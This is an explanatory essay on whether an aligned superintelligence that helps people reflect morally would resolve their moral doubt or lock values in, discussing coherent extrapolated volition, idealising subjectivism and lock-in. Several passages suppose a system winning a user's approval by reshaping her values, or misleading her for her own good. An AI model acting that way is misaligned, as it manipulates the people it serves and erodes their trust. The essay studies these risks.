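# Would an aligned superintelligence that helps people improve their morality reduce moral doubt or lock values in?

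## What are moral doubt, idealised reflection and value lock-in?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make such systems do what people want, have often worried that people's present wishes are a poor guide, since people can be ignorant, inconsistent or unfair. Several proposals therefore have the system act on the values people would hold after ideal reflection, or help people reach those values. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. It is still unclear whether such help would give people better values or only make them surer of the values they ended up with, and whether anyone could later undo the result.

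A woman who eats meat thinks it slightly more likely than not that killing animals for food is permissible, but she cannot dismiss the view that it is seriously wrong. She asks an aligned superintelligence to help her become a more moral person. They spend several weeks discussing farming, animal minds and what people owe to creatures that cannot bargain with them. By the end, she is certain that eating animals is wrong. She gives up meat and thanks the system for its help.

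The conversations may have taught her something by correcting what she had missed or given the wrong weight. Or they may only have ended her doubt. The system is very good at finding words that move her, and it could have left her equally certain that eating meat is fine. In both cases she would give the same account of herself, and her friends would see the same change of diet. Her gratitude doesn't show which happened, because the conversations produced the values she now uses to judge them.

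### Moral doubt

Moral doubt is a person's lack of confidence about which moral view or judgement is right. Philosophers mostly call it moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. They usually represent it by dividing a person's credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, among moral views. Before the conversations, the woman might have put 0.51 on the view that eating animals is permissible and 0.49 on the view that it is gravely wrong. Afterwards she puts all her credence on the view that it is wrong. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, lists assigning such intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt, so these figures are best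 treated as a way to keep track of her confidence, not as measurements of it.

Ignorance of ordinary facts can look much like moral doubt from outside. The woman may not know how farmers keep laying hens, or whether fish feel pain, and finding out could change what she eats without changing her principles. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, illustrate the difference with an argument that Senator Barney should be punished because he accepts bribes and anyone who accepts bribes should be punished. A witness can help to establish that Barney took the money, but not that people who take bribes deserve punishment. A person unsure of the second claim is in moral doubt. Weakness of will is different from both. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe a person who has no doubt to resolve, because she knows that she should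 give her surplus money away and find out which charity does the most good, but who keeps spending it on frivolous things. It would be much less contentious for a superintelligence to teach the woman about hens, or help her keep to a diet she had already chosen, than to settle her principles.

Moral doubt can also affect how someone should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has 49% credence that the members of some species have moral standing, and who can give a human a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. If she follows only the theory she finds most likely, she will harm them, which seems reckless. Many philosophers would have her maximise expected choiceworthiness instead. To do this, she multiplies her credence in each theory by the strength of the reasons it gives for or against the act, then adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration,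 that eating a meal of meat scores +1 if animals do not count and −100 if they do. The sum is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100), or about −48.5, so she should not eat the meat, even though she thinks eating it is probably permissible. If the superintelligence persuaded her to lower her 49% credence to zero, the sum would be +1 and the animals would lose the protection her doubt gave them. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether she was right to drop the view.

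The calculation assumes that +1 and −100 sit on a single scale, and critics object that such a scale is hard to justify when the two theories share so little. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, which discusses a diner torn between common-sense morality and vegetarianism, replies that people can sometimes still decide when they cannot compare the values involved. Other philosophers, called externalists, reject the calculation altogether. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the non-moral facts, not on her credences in moral theories. Elizabeth Harman argues that if those credences mattered, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it is not. An externalist could therefore care only whether the view the woman ended with is true, and not whether she lost her doubt. Many in the debate find externalism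 implausible because people have to act before they know which principles are true.

### What "more moral" can mean

The woman's request was ambiguous. She might have wanted to have more accurate beliefs about right and wrong, to be more motivated to act on those beliefs, or to reason better about moral questions, wherever the reasoning led.

Much of the philosophical work on moral enhancement concerns motivation. Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008) considers a man who can take a pill that dampens some emotion, leaving him with better motives than he would otherwise have had. Landes and colleagues also require better motives, and they don't count a person as improved if she simply does what an adviser tells her. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes interventions that ensure moral improvement from those that only make people more motivated to be moral. If the woman's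 new view is mistaken, stronger motivation will make her act on the mistake more diligently.

If moral improvement means making better judgements, somebody has to say which judgements are better, and ethicists disagree. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, a study of language models as moral assistants, raise this objection to designs in which an AI delivers moral verdicts in a person's place. They add that moral improvement involves much more than learning the right answer. Landes and colleagues use an example to explain part of what is missing. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. She learns that it is raining either way, but in the first case her knowledge depends on his word. If the woman took the superintelligence's word about animals, she may hold a correct verdict without understanding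 it, and people need understanding to cope with situations nobody has advised them on.

Schaefer and Savulescu try to avoid the disagreement among ethicists by focusing on how a person thinks. They list logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of the facts, openness to revision, empathy and freedom from bias. They argue that someone who gets better at these should reach right conclusions more often, and that we can say this without first deciding which conclusions are right. They concede that a person could do well at all six and still be unreliable.

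Openness to revision sits awkwardly with the woman's new certainty. Schaefer and Savulescu mean by it a willingness to change one's view after careful reflection, and a person whose credence is exactly 1 cannot do that by weighing evidence. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a view H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)].

When P(H) is 1, P(not-H) is 0, so the last term vanishes and the result is 1 for any evidence that H allows. People who call themselves certain rarely mean a credence of exactly 1, but high credence has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the woman meets an argument that she would be four times as likely to meet if her view were false as if it were true. The argument would lower a credence of 0.51 to about 0.21, but a credence of 0.999 only to about 0.996.

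### What alignment leaves open

All of these difficulties can arise with a system that is neither hostile nor defective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises common usage as counting an AI system as aligned when it acts in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Researchers disagree about the details, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several conceptions, one of which requires only that a system reliably carry out the tasks its users give it. The woman's superintelligence is aligned in a fairly demanding sense, since it does what she asks in the way she means it and has no hidden aims.

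Alignment in this sense is a relation between a system and a target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people should fix the target in advance rather than reconstruct it from the outcome, and that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system was misaligned. So if the woman leaves with a false belief about animals, the system may still have served her aims, if those aims were themselves mistaken. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and can follow an instruction accurately while working against the user's deeper interests.

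Her aims may also have been unsettled, which is a separate and probably harder problem. She wanted help working out what kind of better person to become. If the system takes her present principles as its target, it can help her live up to them, however bad they are, and Galatolo and colleagues warn that such an assistant risks becoming an echo chamber. If it refuses to serve some principles, whoever chose which ones has already taken a moral position. And if the target is whatever she will approve of at the end, the system can meet it by changing her. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that measuring whether preferences are satisfied does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

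### What the doubt is about

Whether the woman learned anything also depends on whether there was anything to learn. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Joe Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* sets out a non-naturalist version, on which these facts are over and above anything in the natural world. Other realists think they are among the natural facts. For a realist, doubt about eating meat is like doubt about the age of a fossil, because there is an answer, and the conversations moved the woman either towards it or away from it.

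Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts, but they can still hold that her doubt was about something. She can be unsure what her own commitments imply, or whether she would still be comfortable eating bacon after a day in a slaughterhouse, and a conversation can help her find out. Some anti-realists also use words such as "right" and "correct", and Schaefer and Savulescu word their account of reliable judgement so that these anti-realists can accept it. But her commitments may not settle some questions, and she or the system would have created any certainty she had about those.

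Idealising subjectivism is an anti-realist view that matters especially here because it seems to give a superintelligence a well-defined job. On this view, a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of herself would value, and these things have value for her because that version would value them. Her idealised values are those she would hold after idealised reflection, an imagined process in which she thinks about her values with full information, more time and fewer errors. Moral doubt then becomes something like uncertainty about what she would care about if she had thought it all through. A superintelligence might be extremely good at predicting this. It might also lead her through a process that only resembles idealised reflection, and this would be hard to detect, since manipulation and insight can both end in a sincere change of mind and, on this view, there is no independent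 moral fact to check the result against.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future and, in practice, nobody can revise it any longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) observes that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change would exclude some of the central cases, in which the people in power could change their views and reorganise society but never do. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on likelihood. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in on this definition does not require force. One of Forethought's examples is a religious zealot who uses some future technology to make himself so certain of his faith that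 no new evidence could ever rationally change his mind.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Robin Hanson complains that the term "value lock-in" mixes two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, competition among many parties gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values from changing, since firms, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely and their values often change greatly. His examples are a good reason not to assume that anything long-lived has locked-in values, though none of these institutions had the means to fix its members' convictions directly.

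Lock-in deserves separate treatment because it removes the limit on how much damage a moral mistake can do. Suppose a mistaken moral view does damage L every year, and that each year there is a chance p that people notice the mistake and correct it. Over a long future, the expected damage is about L/p. If p is 2%, that is fifty years' worth of damage, whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or a million. Lock-in reduces p to zero, so the damage becomes L multiplied by the whole length of the future. In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill concludes that it would be worth spending many centuries on a "long reflection", a period of safety in which people work out their values before they take irreversible steps such as locking values in or settling other stars.

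The woman's certainty about meat is far from lock-in. A farmer with good arguments might change her mind, she might lose faith in the system, and her children will make up their own minds. Lock-in would be a greater concern if most people with power had asked the same superintelligence the same question and become as sure as she is.

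## How would a superintelligence work out what people would want on reflection?

A superintelligence could also predict what the woman would conclude about animals if she thought about them for long enough and with fewer mistakes. It could then act on that prediction without spending weeks discussing animals with her or changing her mind. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something like this for all of humanity. He assumed that engineers already knew how to make a superintelligence pursue a chosen goal, and asked which goal they should choose. He thought they would be wrong to write in their favourite moral principles, because those principles might be mistaken and all later generations would be stuck with them. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the system would instead work out what humanity would want after idealised reflection, and act where those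 wishes agree.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one that contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A a "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he said without helping him.

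We can describe what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed, and will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for A only because of a bad guess. If he had known the facts, he would have asked for B. These descriptions all fit Fred's case, but they may not all hold if the helper can change him. Suppose it gives him the empty box and then makes him fond of empty boxes. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he did want the diamond when he asked, and he would have chosen B if he had known where it was. If a system has great influence over people's feelings, only these last two descriptions offer much of a safeguard.

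The diamond example involves only one missing fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might reject many of his people's beliefs along the way. The system would need a procedure that starts with a model of Fred's mind, adds the system's own knowledge, and estimates what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic", and most of his proposal is about what it should do.

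### The four directions

Yudkowsky names four ways the system should extrapolate a person. One is knowing more, as in the diamond example. Another is thinking faster, which he interprets broadly to include thinking better. For example, someone may plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show them a much simpler way they would prefer.

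Yudkowsky also wants the system to ask what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. A system that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

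Much of the moral result depends on this direction, which relies on Fred's own ideals. If Fred had wished to be more ruthless, the same step would have made his extrapolated self more dangerous. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this risk for humanity as a whole. He calls it a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still doesn't want programmers to rule this out in advance, because they would then be deciding the outcome themselves.

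The remaining direction is having "grown up farther together". People change their minds partly by living and arguing with other people, and Yudkowsky hoped the system's prediction would include the social influences that make people kinder. He did not want it to predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell. The prediction could leave out influences people would rather not have, such as trashy television.

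In principle, the system estimates how a person's opinions would develop over fifty years if she gained new knowledge and had a year to think. Nobody actually goes through this process. The system would count only the desires she would want it to count.

### Spread, muddle and distance

A prediction like this could be very uncertain, so Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how much the system should trust it, which he expected to replace later with something more elegant.

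Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolated wish. Suppose the system finds that the woman who eats meat would come to reject eating it in 70% of the ways her reflection could go and accept it in the other 30%. Even a more intelligent system might be unable to reduce this spread, because some of it could come from chance events or from calculations that no computer could finish. Muddle is self-contradiction in the wish. The woman's wish would be muddled if she would resent the system both for closing the slaughterhouses and for leaving them open.

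Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible even with a patient explanation. Yudkowsky thinks that people should stick to short distances when they help their friends, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He thinks a superintelligence would need different precautions, and he would let it go beyond short distances.

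Spread is the nearest thing in CEV to moral doubt, but it measures uncertainty in the prediction of what a person would want, not how unsure the person feels. The woman could feel quite certain that meat is fine even if her extrapolated wishes had a large spread, or feel torn even if almost every course of reflection would lead her to the same answer.

### From wishes to action

After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the system looks for what Yudkowsky calls coherence, meaning strong agreement between them. It weighs how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the system should act only where extrapolated wishes agree and keep acceptable options open elsewhere, not that the wishes are sure to agree.

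On the original rules, the system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Spread, muddle and distance weaken the case for bringing something about faster than they weaken the case for preventing it. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

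This caution resembles how expected choiceworthiness protected animals from a woman who thought eating them was probably permissible. A 49% chance that people would come to see factory farming as a grave wrong might be enough for the system to block a vast expansion of it, but not nearly enough to redesign everyone's diet.

Yudkowsky thought the system could estimate how many people would agree with a proposal after extrapolation, without predicting any individual exactly. It might, for example, be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% would agree. He thought this could be enough for "emergency first aid", his term for a limited set of measures that most people's extrapolated selves would obviously want. In his view, if human wishes proved too chaotic even for that, the system should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

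### A first step that could replace itself

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic". He meant it to find out what people would want to run in its place, not to be a permanent government. On reflection, people might want a different way of extrapolating their wishes, a constitution, or no powerful AI at all. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right, as long as their first version could find and correct its own mistakes.

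While finishing the essay, he noticed that he had confused this purpose with another, describing a pleasant world to live in. Two days after writing the essay, he announced that it was "already obsolete". He meant the rules about coherence and influence, not CEV as a whole. He had come to think that those rules might not belong in the first version. If the system needed near-unanimous agreement before it could change its own rules, people might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He left the old rules in the text to show that he was still working on them.

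Rules that make the system slow to act protect people from a bad extrapolation, but they can also stop anyone from correcting the system's own faults. Yudkowsky was more worried about steps that nobody could reverse. He rejected giving each person a separate extrapolated volition from the start because he thought a collective process could later choose an individual one, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules for how they interacted.

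An initial dynamic that can be revised may still produce a result that can't be. Yudkowsky guessed that its successor would contain a bill of rights, and that people's extrapolated selves might bind every later system to it forever, even if humanity changed its mind. He considered having one person, the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome before anything irreversible happened and answer only yes or no. A judge who could ask for amendments would be shaping the future, and Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to be able to stop the process but not direct it.

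### Yudkowsky's later reservations

Yudkowsky kept the central idea. In a later blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still referred readers to the 2004 essay for why programmers should not build in their own list of good causes. But he became much more reluctant to recommend that anyone try CEV soon.

The fullest restatement is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed. It describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only if its builders are extremely confident they can aim it at a complicated target. It recommends that their first advanced AI instead be a more limited system, built for a particular task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and that they treat CEV as something they might all agree to do afterwards. The article briefly defines CEV as what people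 would want if they knew more, thought faster, considered more arguments, and had better self-understanding and self-control. This definition leaves out growing up together, the part of the 2004 version that made reflection a social process.

Arbital also proposes that the system extrapolate the wishes of all living people, but not those of animals. The result would still protect animals if people would come to care about them on reflection. If people would not, programmers who had included animals directly would have locked in their own opinion. A small group that cared strongly might be enough to protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence. Animals' fate would then depend on what humans turn out to want, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks that animals have claims of their own.

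Checking the result is also difficult. If the ancient Greeks had built a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) system, they might have rejected its output for having too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they had refused to look, a programming error could have destroyed them. Arbital's compromise is again to let one person approve or stop the process but not edit it.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note conceding that Thomas Cederborg had found a serious error in one method of combining people's wishes. In this method, groups bargain over the future, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they cannot agree. Suppose that 99% of people would create a world worth +1 to the others, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to them. For the majority, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would prefer an empty universe, worth 0, so the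 1% could demand almost everything in return for not making hell. Yudkowsky wrote that people who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, are not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. The flaw is in the bargaining method, not in idealised reflection, but a superintelligence would need some method of combining wishes, and an error in that method could be as bad as an error about values.

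He and Nate Soares also think that discussing the details of CEV is a distraction for now. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that these details would matter if people knew how to aim a superintelligence precisely, but that nobody knows how yet.

### Philosophical ancestors and relatives

Philosophers used idealised people to explain morality long before anyone proposed building one into a machine. In 1952, Roderick Firth suggested that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Anybody with these qualities could be Firth's observer, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the particular people who are alive.

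Peter Railton's work in the 1980s is closer. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. This may differ from what the informed version would want for itself. A version of the woman who knew everything would have no use for a library card, but she might want her less knowledgeable self to have one. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), similarly explained reasons for action in terms of what people would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He thought that moral claims presuppose that fully rational people would converge. CEV can work with less convergence, because the system is supposed to do nothing on questions where people would differ.

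Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the idea to explain what "right" means. On this theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what her present way of making decisions would lead to if she knew more, considered more valid arguments and understood herself better. A pill that made her approve of murder would not change the answer, because the question refers to the mind she had before she took it. The article classes this as a kind of moral realism, but on the definitions used here it is idealising subjectivism, since the answer still comes from her own mind.

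The pill example helps with the worry that a system could win the woman's approval by changing her, because a target based on her present mind stays the same when she changes. Somebody still has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely alter her opinions. Arbital's extreme case is a rotating pattern of pixels that hijacks the brain, and the proposed test is whether she would endorse being moved in that way. The pixels obviously fail, but it is harder to say whether she would endorse being moved by a beautifully told story about a pig.

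Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "indirect normativity" for the wider strategy, in which builders specify a way to work out what a superintelligence should value, rather than the values themselves, and leave most of the thinking to the system. CEV is one example. Bostrom also considers telling the system to do whatever is morally right, a proposal he calls moral rightness. Because this ignores what people would want, the system might find that morality requires something almost everyone would hate, and it would have no guidance if there were no moral facts. Under his alternative, moral permissibility, the system would choose the morally permissible act that best fits humanity's CEV.

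The woman's case shows how much these goals can differ. If eating animals is gravely wrong but no amount of reflection would lead people to see it, a system that followed CEV would let them continue. A system that followed moral rightness or moral permissibility would not help them do so. Only the last two goals make the system's conclusions about right and wrong independent of human psychology, but both require it to answer whether moral realism is true, a question CEV was designed to avoid.

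Paul Christiano tried to state the strategy mathematically in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). He imagined a detailed mathematical model of a particular person's brain, placed in a simulated setting where that person had enormous computing power, as much time as they needed, and the ability to copy themselves or build tools to help. The person would then write down a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the AI's goal would be to maximise that function. The AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, because it could reason about what the function would probably be, much as a mathematician can have good evidence about a number that nobody has calculated. Christiano's version replaces Yudkowsky's four directions with one person's judgement about how to deliberate, so the result depends heavily on whose brain it is and whether they would stay sane.

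### What makes a mind wiser?

All these proposals assume that some process of change would make a person wiser. Critics of CEV argue that it never explains what kind of process this is, or what kind of mind can go through it.

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. It has a goal, a map and a way of making plans, so it should be easy to extrapolate. With a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it would try to vacuum the whole Earth, but it still wouldn't question whether clean floors are worth so much effort. People, however, sometimes change their goals when they understand their lives better. A theory of extrapolation should explain what people have that the vacuum cleaner lacks, and how an engineer could tell whether a model of a person had captured it. A simple statistical model of someone's social media posts presumably wouldn't capture it, and even a far more detailed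 model might not.

The critics also ask why the system should act on what extrapolated people desire rather than, for example, what they dream about at night. Desires seem a much better guide, but CEV does not explain why. And a person who matured inside a simulation would learn from a world that its designers had built. If the designers believed in astrology and adjusted the simulation until it matched their beliefs, a person could study there for thousands of years and only become more convinced that astrology was true.

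Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He agrees that asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser is circular. He proposes starting with changes that are easier to describe, such as having more knowledge and more time, and asking what people changed in those ways would count as wisdom. The system could then extrapolate them a little in that direction and ask again, while tracking how far they had moved from their current selves.

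This is a good reply to the demand for a complete theory of wisdom. It also suggests how Fred differs from the vacuum cleaner, which has no opinion about its own goals. Fred wishes that he did not hate Steve, and the extrapolation can start from that wish. The reply is much weaker on the question of models. If the engineers' model of Fred had lost his capacity to question himself, every later step would lack it too, and the answers might still look coherent. Yudkowsky's safeguard of shutting down when the extrapolation is chaotic would not catch this. The Last Judge might not do better, because a wise answer might look just as strange as a broken one.

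Arbital suggests that a system that understands what its builders mean could help implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It might fill in many details, but it could not recover a precise idea of growing wiser from builders who had only a vague one.

### What proposals from 2026 keep and drop

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, keep the idea that AI should serve people's aspirations rather than their existing preferences. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a right answer is what people would want. They instead propose a fixed floor, which requires the AI to aim for competence at the user's task within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, the AI can adapt to the many values on which people reasonably differ.

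Kazeev and Phan's case for honesty bears directly on moral help. A patient who is overconfident in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it, so a system that aims only at good outcomes has a reason to mislead her. A CEV system would do so if idealised people would approve, but Kazeev and Phan rule out even well-meant deception, whatever people would want. They also point out that CEV's procedure already includes knowledge and good thinking, and that engineers can test a system's accuracy today but not its account of humanity's extrapolated wishes.

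Yudkowsky would probably see the floor as another short list of principles that programmers shouldn't write. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. Kazeev and Phan reduce this danger by publishing successive versions of the floor and inviting challenges to it. This lets people correct the floor, but it again requires good human judgement about whether a correction is an improvement.

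*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, treats CEV as a precursor of its own plan for AI that helps people flourish. Unlike CEV, it does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. It proposes systems that help many people and communities with their own goals as those goals develop, and that let users decide what kind of improvement, if any, they want. It compares these systems to a good doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from superior judgement but keeps the final choice. This approach avoids the need to predict humanity's final wishes, and it means that each user's present ideas determine where the help begins.

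### Acting, telling and helping

A superintelligence could use idealised reflection in three ways, which people often confuse. It could predict the woman's idealised values and act on them, tell her what she would conclude, or help her reflect and wait for her to reach her own conclusion. Each would affect her doubts differently.

CEV is mainly a proposal for how a superintelligence should act. Yudkowsky did not want the system to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he thought they should work out their own philosophy. He denied that a CEV would have any moral authority, and said he would not feel the slightest obligation to change his opinions to match it. The woman could therefore keep her credences of 0.51 and 0.49. But her doubt would have much less influence on the world, because what happened to farm animals would depend on the system's prediction. It would also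 be hard for the system to keep its conclusions completely secret. If every factory farm closed one morning, she could guess what it had found, and it would be strange if this did not affect her views.

According to Arbital, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells someone that she would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, she has learned something about whether eating them is right. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.49 to the claim that she would reject meat on reflection, and the AI's reports on such questions are correct 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it reports that she would reject meat, her credence should rise to (0.95 × 0.49) / (0.95 × 0.49 + 0.05 × 0.51), or about 0.95. Without hearing any argument about animals, she has lost most of her doubt about what she would conclude.

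If a superintelligence tells someone what she would value on reflection, how much moral doubt she should lose depends on what she thinks morality is. If her idealised values determine right and wrong, doubt about what she would value on reflection is the same as moral doubt. If there are independent moral facts, the superintelligence's report is only as good as her idealised self's ability to find them. The report can also increase her doubt if the superintelligence is honest about how much her conclusions would vary with the way she reflected. Someone who was sure that eating meat was fine ought to be less sure after hearing that half of the ways she might reflect would lead her to reject it. Yudkowsky worried that people would make a habit of asking. If they always asked their extrapolated selves for answers, he thought, they might eventually hear that asking was the only way they knew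 of finding answers. The extrapolation would then have no independent human thinking left to extend.

A system that helps the woman reflect and waits for her conclusions would not necessarily reduce her doubts. It could show her a farm, correct her mistakes about animal minds and give her the best arguments on each side, and she might finish with more questions than she had at the start. Laukkonen and colleagues' plan and the woman's original request are closest to this approach. Yudkowsky's proposal is partly similar, since he hoped that CEV would give humanity time to grow up and that people would take over by direct vote once they were wise enough. The long reflection would give a whole society time to reflect in the same way.

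If the animals are suffering, waiting lets that continue. But helping her removes the protection of tying the target to her present mind, because she will judge the result with values that the help has partly formed. The system has to show her something first, such as the farm or the arguments for eating meat, and two equally honest systems that started with different things might leave her with different values.

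## Would idealised reflection lead everyone to the same values?

If every honest way of helping the woman reflect led her to the same values, it would hardly matter whether the system first showed her the farm or the arguments for eating meat. If everyone else also reached those values, however they were helped, a CEV system would have plenty of agreement to act on. But if different ways of reflecting lead to different values, whoever designs the help partly chooses the values people reach.

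### Why reflection might bring people together

Many moral disagreements come from mistakes that reflection could remove. A man might spend all his spare money on keeping his puppy happy, not knowing that it is artificial and feels nothing. He would stop worrying about its happiness if he found out. Someone else might campaign passionately for a cause mainly to impress a friend, and would lose interest if she recognised this. A third person might think it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving money that would save a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two, so he has to give up at least one of these beliefs. If most people in his position gave up the same one, their views would move closer together.

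He has to change one of his three beliefs to be consistent, but that doesn't determine which one. Two people who start with the same inconsistency can therefore resolve it in opposite ways and end up disagreeing more than they did before.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham gives us some reason to hope that reflection would lead people to the same values. In the late eighteenth century, he was already arguing for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and the protection of animals. If careful reflection tends towards particular values, we would expect some people to reach them early. But people today pick out Bentham because they share so many of his conclusions, and a society that had developed different values would pick out other thinkers as ahead of their time.

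Moral realists have a more general reason to expect convergence. If there are moral facts, and good inquiry brings people closer to them, then people who inquire well should also come closer to agreeing with each other, much as astronomers with different telescopes come to agree about the distance to a star. But realism doesn't guarantee that people can discover the moral facts, so a lack of agreement would not refute it. Anti-realists can expect some convergence too, because people have a lot of psychology in common, and there are some values that almost no one would hold after long reflection. Agreement would therefore not prove realism.

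More knowledge might not settle every question about values. An athlete who knew everything about physiology would still have to choose between training for marathons and training for sprints, since both are ways of being fit. "Doing good impartially" may also take more than one form. Two people could understand every implication of maximising average well-being and of maximising total well-being, and still differ on which they prefer. An anti-realist who thinks we can't work out from present knowledge what to want for its own sake has little reason to think we could do so from complete knowledge.

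### Which kind of reflection is ideal?

Idealising subjectivists have to say which changes to a person count as idealisation. A blow to the head or brainwashing could change the woman's values. A realist can reject these as bad ways to find the moral facts, but a subjectivist can't give that reason, because on this view there is no right answer about her values until we know which process counts. Even some philosophers drawn to the view think this is a serious problem.

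The philosopher David Enoch uses a watch to make a related objection, in a 2005 passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a review of this literature by the writer Gwern. People check that a watch has good batteries because it then tracks the time more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to check the batteries. Subjectivists believe that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for her, so they need some other reason to prefer those attitudes to her current ones. They can reply that she wants to be well informed, but then the choice of a process of reflection depends on what she happens to want.

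Full information seems the most natural standard. It works well for the man with the robot puppy, who already knows what he cares about and is wrong only about whether the puppy can feel. But a person who knew everything relevant to her values might need a mind vastly larger than any human's. Suppose a version of you with a brain the size of a galaxy describes its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something you have no concept for. It says the result probably isn't conscious, in your sense of the word, but that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. You would agree if you went through the process that produced that version of you, but this doesn't tell you whether it has discovered something precious or become an alien only distantly connected to you.

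The difficulty also arises with much smaller changes. A novel might contain no false statements or logical errors but regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too thinks it would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her that she had been wrong. It isn't obvious whether her idealised self should have read it. A machine that produces intense bliss would raise a similar question if everyone who used it came to think that nothing else mattered as much.

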